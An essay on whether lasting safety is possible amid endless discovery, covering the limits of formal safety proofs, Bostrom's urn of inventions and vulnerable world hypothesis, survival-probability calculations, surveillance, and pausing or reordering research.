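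The theorem also depends on a mathematical model of the hardware. While writing the proof, the researchers found a bug in the official model of RISC-V processors. They also assume that each core's writes reach shared memory in the order the core made them, which the RISC-V standard doesn't require of all chips. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified distributed systems and found 16 bugs, which came from false assumptions about the software around the verified parts.

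For AI systems that act in the world, the model would have to include much more than a processor. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes that developers of sufficiently dangerous systems should have to show that those systems are safe, as builders of other critical infrastructure do. The approach combines a mathematical model of how the AI system affects the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that produces a checkable guarantee, which holds only relative to the model.

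Critics doubt that anyone can write a good enough model of the physical world. Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 essay on LessWrong that proofs about AI systems operating in the world could at best cover rough approximations of it. This objection is strong for systems like a general assistant, whose effects depend on how millions of people react. It is weaker for a machine with a narrow job, such as controlling a valve, because engineers can build in a safety margin that covers most errors in the model.

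The specification may be just as hard to write. Fox quotes the philosopher Bertrand Russell's warning that "everything is vague to a degree you do not realize" until you try to make it precise. Nobody has a precise definition of harming people that a program could test, and a judge like Melo's would need one.

New discoveries can also undermine an old proof without revealing any mistake in its logic. In 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues showed that repeatedly reading the same rows of a memory chip can change the data stored in neighbouring rows. Within a year, researchers at Google had used the effect to let an ordinary program take control of a computer. A proof that assumes memory keeps what a program stores doesn't apply to such a chip.

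## Whether endless discovery means endless danger

If a newly discovered effect in memory chips can defeat an old safety proof, a civilization that never stops discovering things may never be safe. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom suggested that the danger might pass, because people might develop many of the possible revolutionary technologies within several hundred years. If these were bound to cause disaster, they would have done so by then, and a civilization that survived that period might last a very long time.

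This works only if the number of revolutionary technologies, or at least of dangerous ones, is finite. If new dangerous ones keep arriving, surviving the first thousand doesn't guarantee surviving the next. Even if the number is finite, technologies that already exist can remain dangerous. Nuclear weapons have existed since 1945 and could still cause a disaster in any year.

### The urn of inventions

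Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People can draw balls but have "no ability to put them back into the urn".

Nick Bostrom's main example starts in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom imagines instead that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard couldn't have kept this secret for long, because to persuade other physicists to stop publishing he would have had to tell them why.

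Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. The hypothesis assumes a world with limited policing, limited global governance and a wide range of human motives, including a few people who would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. By devastation Bostrom means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people or a halving of world output for more than a decade. He argues that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false, but he doesn't claim that it is true.

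A civilization that empties an urn of 1,000 balls, one of them black, is certain to draw the black one, so emptying the urn would not in itself make anyone safe. If the urn is endless but contains only a few black balls, the danger also ends at some point, though nobody could tell which black ball was the last.

Dangerous inventions also outnumber the basic capabilities in Bostrom's completion conjecture. He advises against research on enriching uranium with lasers, for example, because a method that used less energy or smaller plants would make bombs easier to get. Civilization can already cause nuclear explosions, but such a method would let many more people do so. A civilization could therefore have every important basic capability and still invent a disastrously cheap way of using one. Costs can't fall below zero, so this kind of progress must level off too, but possibly only after anyone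 can afford the weapon.

### Adding up the risks

The philosopher Toby Ord named the goal "existential security" in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, which *What is existential security* quotes at length. It is "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". An existential risk is one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, through extinction or an unrecoverable collapse or dystopia.

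Even a low risk per discovery leaves no chance of surviving forever if the risk never falls. Let h(t) be the chance that discovery number t causes such a catastrophe, and suppose for now that the discoveries are independent. The chance of surviving the first T discoveries is (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(T)). The chance of surviving forever is above zero exactly when no single h(t) equals 1 and the sum of all the h(t) is finite.

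The chance of surviving a discovery with risk h is 1 − h, which is never more than e^(−h). The chance of surviving every discovery so far is therefore at most e^(−S), where S is the sum of their risks, and it shrinks to zero if S grows without limit. If the sum of all the risks is finite, the risks remaining after some point add up to less than 1/2. The chance that any of those later discoveries is fatal can't exceed that sum, so a civilization that reaches that point has a better than even chance of lasting for ever.

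| Risk from discovery t | Chance of surviving 100 | Chance of surviving 1,000 | Chance of surviving for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent every time | 37 percent | 0.004 percent | 0 |
| 1/(t + 1) | 1 percent | 0.1 percent | 0 |
| 1/(t + 1)^2 | 50.5 percent | 50.05 percent | 50 percent |

In the second row, the chance of surviving T discoveries is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 and so on. Each numerator cancels the denominator before it, leaving 1/(T + 1). The risk from each discovery falls towards zero, and is only a tenth of a percent by the thousandth, but it falls so slowly that the chance of survival also approaches zero. In the third row, the product 3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 and so on comes to (T + 2)/(2(T + 1)), which never drops below one half.

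Endless discovery is therefore compatible with lasting safety. Bostrom similarly stated that a civilization's cycle of collapse and recovery is certain to end unless the chance of ending it falls to zero fast enough.

Ord measures risk per century rather than per discovery. At a constant risk of 1 percent per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average. If people cut the risk by a tenth each century, to 0.9 percent, then 0.81 percent and so on, humanity would have a better than 90 percent chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. *What is existential security* adds that the risk doesn't have to keep falling if the future is finite. At a constant 1 in 100 trillion per year, the total risk over a trillion years is about 1 percent.

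These are illustrations, since nobody knows the real values of h(t). Engler and Fischer (2024), in *Drawing blanks and winning*, tried to quantify the catastrophic risk in Bostrom's urn, but no civilization has a record of black balls from which to estimate how often they come up.

### What could make the risks fall

A defence that no later discovery can undo would permanently remove one danger. The one-time pad provably does this for secret messages, but few physical defences come with such a proof. In Bostrom's account, a vulnerability opens when someone makes a dangerous discovery and closes when protection becomes affordable. Some vulnerabilities may never close, since he thinks there may be no adequate protection against nuclear weapons. He also allows that destruction may have the advantage over protection even when technology is nearly as good as it can get.

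Ord is more hopeful about general precautions. Better institutions for managing risk, and a more patient and prudent civilization, would reduce the danger in many later centuries at once. The risk could then keep falling without people having to work ever harder to reduce it.

Controlling who can use a discovery would also help. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people worldwide, would cause mass destruction whatever the penalty. Halving their number might cut the risk from easily made weapons by only 5 or 10 percent, because one person with a sufficiently destructive weapon could cause a catastrophe. He therefore considers worldwide surveillance through cameras and microphones that everyone would have to wear, which would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1 percent of world output.

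Surveillance on this scale brings its own danger, since it could lead to an unrecoverable dystopia, which Ord counts as an existential catastrophe. The essay *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* accepts that black balls may exist but rejects this remedy. The astronomer Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, argues that totalitarian rule helps to create the people who want to destroy civilization. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade the Earth years after Red Guards kill her father. The novel is an illustration, not evidence, but the concern is reasonable. Narrower controls, such as letting only a few closely watched companies make DNA to order, would protect against fewer dangers but do much less harm.

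Distance between settlements can make the risk of losing them all fall over time, even if no settlement becomes safer. Suppose each settlement has a 10 percent chance of destruction every century, independently of the others, and the survivors always rebuild the lost settlements and add one more. If they start with two settlements, the chance of losing all of them is 1 percent in the first century, 0.1 percent in the second, 0.01 percent in the third and so on. The chance that someone survives forever is about 98.9 percent.

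The calculation fails if a single event, such as a war between settlements or the spread of self-copying machines, can reach all of them. If such an event had a constant chance of happening each century, even 0.1 percent, it would eventually happen.

Unexplored kinds of capability may also run low. Ord suggests that the stock of new man-made risks may be limited because technology may reach a ceiling. If most later discoveries are small variations on what people can already do, as saturation suggests, h(t) should fall quickly. A reader replying to the forum post *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* argues that the risk should fall because richer and smarter people will spend more on not dying, but expects them to stop when further safety costs more than it is worth. If a constant risk remains at that point, however small, the sum still has no limit.

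### Combinations and hidden mistakes

Safety is harder to sustain than progress because useful inventions can make up for many useless ones, but not for one that destroys civilization.

Discoveries are also linked. Bostrom modifies his picture by imagining strings between the balls, so that pulling one out drags others along. *Quantum computers as an amplifier for existential risk* (2022) gives the example of quantum computers, which could simulate matter in ways that speed up many technologies at once, including dangerous ones, though the same simulations might help reduce some risks.

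Two harmless discoveries may be dangerous together, and the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of discoveries. Suppose discovery number t carries the risk 1/(t + 1)^2 from the table, and an equal risk in combination with each of the t − 1 earlier discoveries. Its total risk is then roughly 1/t, and the sum of these risks grows without limit. Including the combinations lowers the chance of surviving 1,000 discoveries from about one half to about 0.3 percent, and the chance approaches zero as discoveries continue.

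Dependence between discoveries can also help a civilization. Suppose there is an even chance that the urn contains no black balls, and that if it does contain some, each draw carries a 1 percent risk of catastrophe. The chance of surviving for ever is then one half, even if nobody makes discovery safer. The survival formula still holds for dependent discoveries if h(t) means the chance of catastrophe given survival so far.

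People may also misjudge h(t). Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, and they were right. Before the Castle Bravo test in 1954, physicists calculated a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the bomb produced 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would not contribute. Bostrom remarks that it was lucky the error was in the second calculation rather than the first.

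*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, by the physicist Adrian Kent, describes a similar problem with a study of whether a particle collider could destroy the world. The study's second version removed the reassuring descriptions of the risk and acknowledged that its limits on the risk could fail if some further pessimistic hypotheses were true.

Such mistakes may keep the risk from each discovery above some minimum. Suppose experts declare every new discovery safe, one assessment in 10,000 contains a serious mistake, and one such mistake in 10,000 hides a catastrophe. Each discovery then carries a risk of 1 in 100 million. That would allow a very long future, but not an endless one unless people kept getting better at checking their reasoning.

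### Whether a mature civilization could still be surprised

One way to avoid surprises is to map technologies before anyone builds them. Ćirković wants researchers to work out which inventions depend on which others, identify the black balls, and presumably avoid building them. He thinks this is feasible because engineers develop every technology in explainable steps, usually by building on neighbouring technologies. He answers the objection that the task is too complex by listing past pessimists, including the philosopher Auguste Comte, who thought that nobody would ever know what distant stars are made of.

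The list shows only that some confident pessimists were wrong. A detailed map would probably reduce surprises, but including a black ball might tell people how to make one. Szilard faces this problem in Bostrom's story. Bostrom notes that assessing risks can increase them. He also expects superintelligent machines to give a civilization much better foresight, if people survive their creation.

Kent (2026), in *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, gives a reason to doubt that any map would be complete. He argues that physicists may well find laws beyond quantum theory, perhaps including new kinds of measurement that extract more information from a quantum system than current theory allows. Such measurements could dramatically change quantum computing and cryptography. Most of his colleagues think the discovery of new laws is less likely than he does. He has bet the physicist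 Renato Renner one case of wine against a hundred that physics will go beyond the standard theory of quantum measurement by 2040, a bet that would break even if the chance were about 1 percent.

A map based on today's physics would leave out whatever such measurements made possible. A later civilization could make the same mistake if it wrongly believed its physics was complete. This supports the possibility of a late surprise but doesn't imply an endless series of them, since there may be few enough laws of physics to learn them all.

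Known laws can surprise people too, because nobody can work out all their consequences. Wolfram expects computationally irreducible processes to keep producing surprises forever. But only surprises that could destroy every settlement matter for lasting safety, and a civilization could become much better at containing the rest.

### Giving up research

Bostrom calls a general halt to discovery "exceedingly unpromising" as a way to avoid its dangers, because nearly all inventive activity everywhere would have to end. He would also count permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe in itself. According to his earlier paper, people would have to overcome a powerful drive to invent, enforce the halt in every country and against every underground movement, and keep it up for tens of thousands of years. The mind control or global surveillance needed to do this might transform human life as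 much as the technologies it prevented.

Stopping research would not bring the risk to zero either, because existing weapons, asteroids and volcanoes would remain. If natural hazards had a constant 1 in 10,000 chance of ending civilization each century, the chance of surviving them for a million years would be 37 percent. Further research could lower that risk, for example by making it possible to deflect asteroids.

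A temporary pause faces fewer objections. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) models a coming "time of perils" that more science brings closer. It also considers the case in which this period has already begun, so a pause can no longer prevent it. If each discovery's risk depended only on its place in the sequence, slowing down would postpone a disaster but not make it less likely. A delay improves the odds only if people use the time to prepare defences.

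Bostrom therefore recommends holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that defences arrive first. For example, funders could favour disease monitoring and better air filters, and discourage work that would make it easier for amateurs to build a pathogen. Even a month's delay could matter if a dangerous technology carried a significant risk every month until a defence existed. He accepts that choosing the order of inventions is difficult, and that it offers no lasting solution where a defence is much harder to develop than the weapon.
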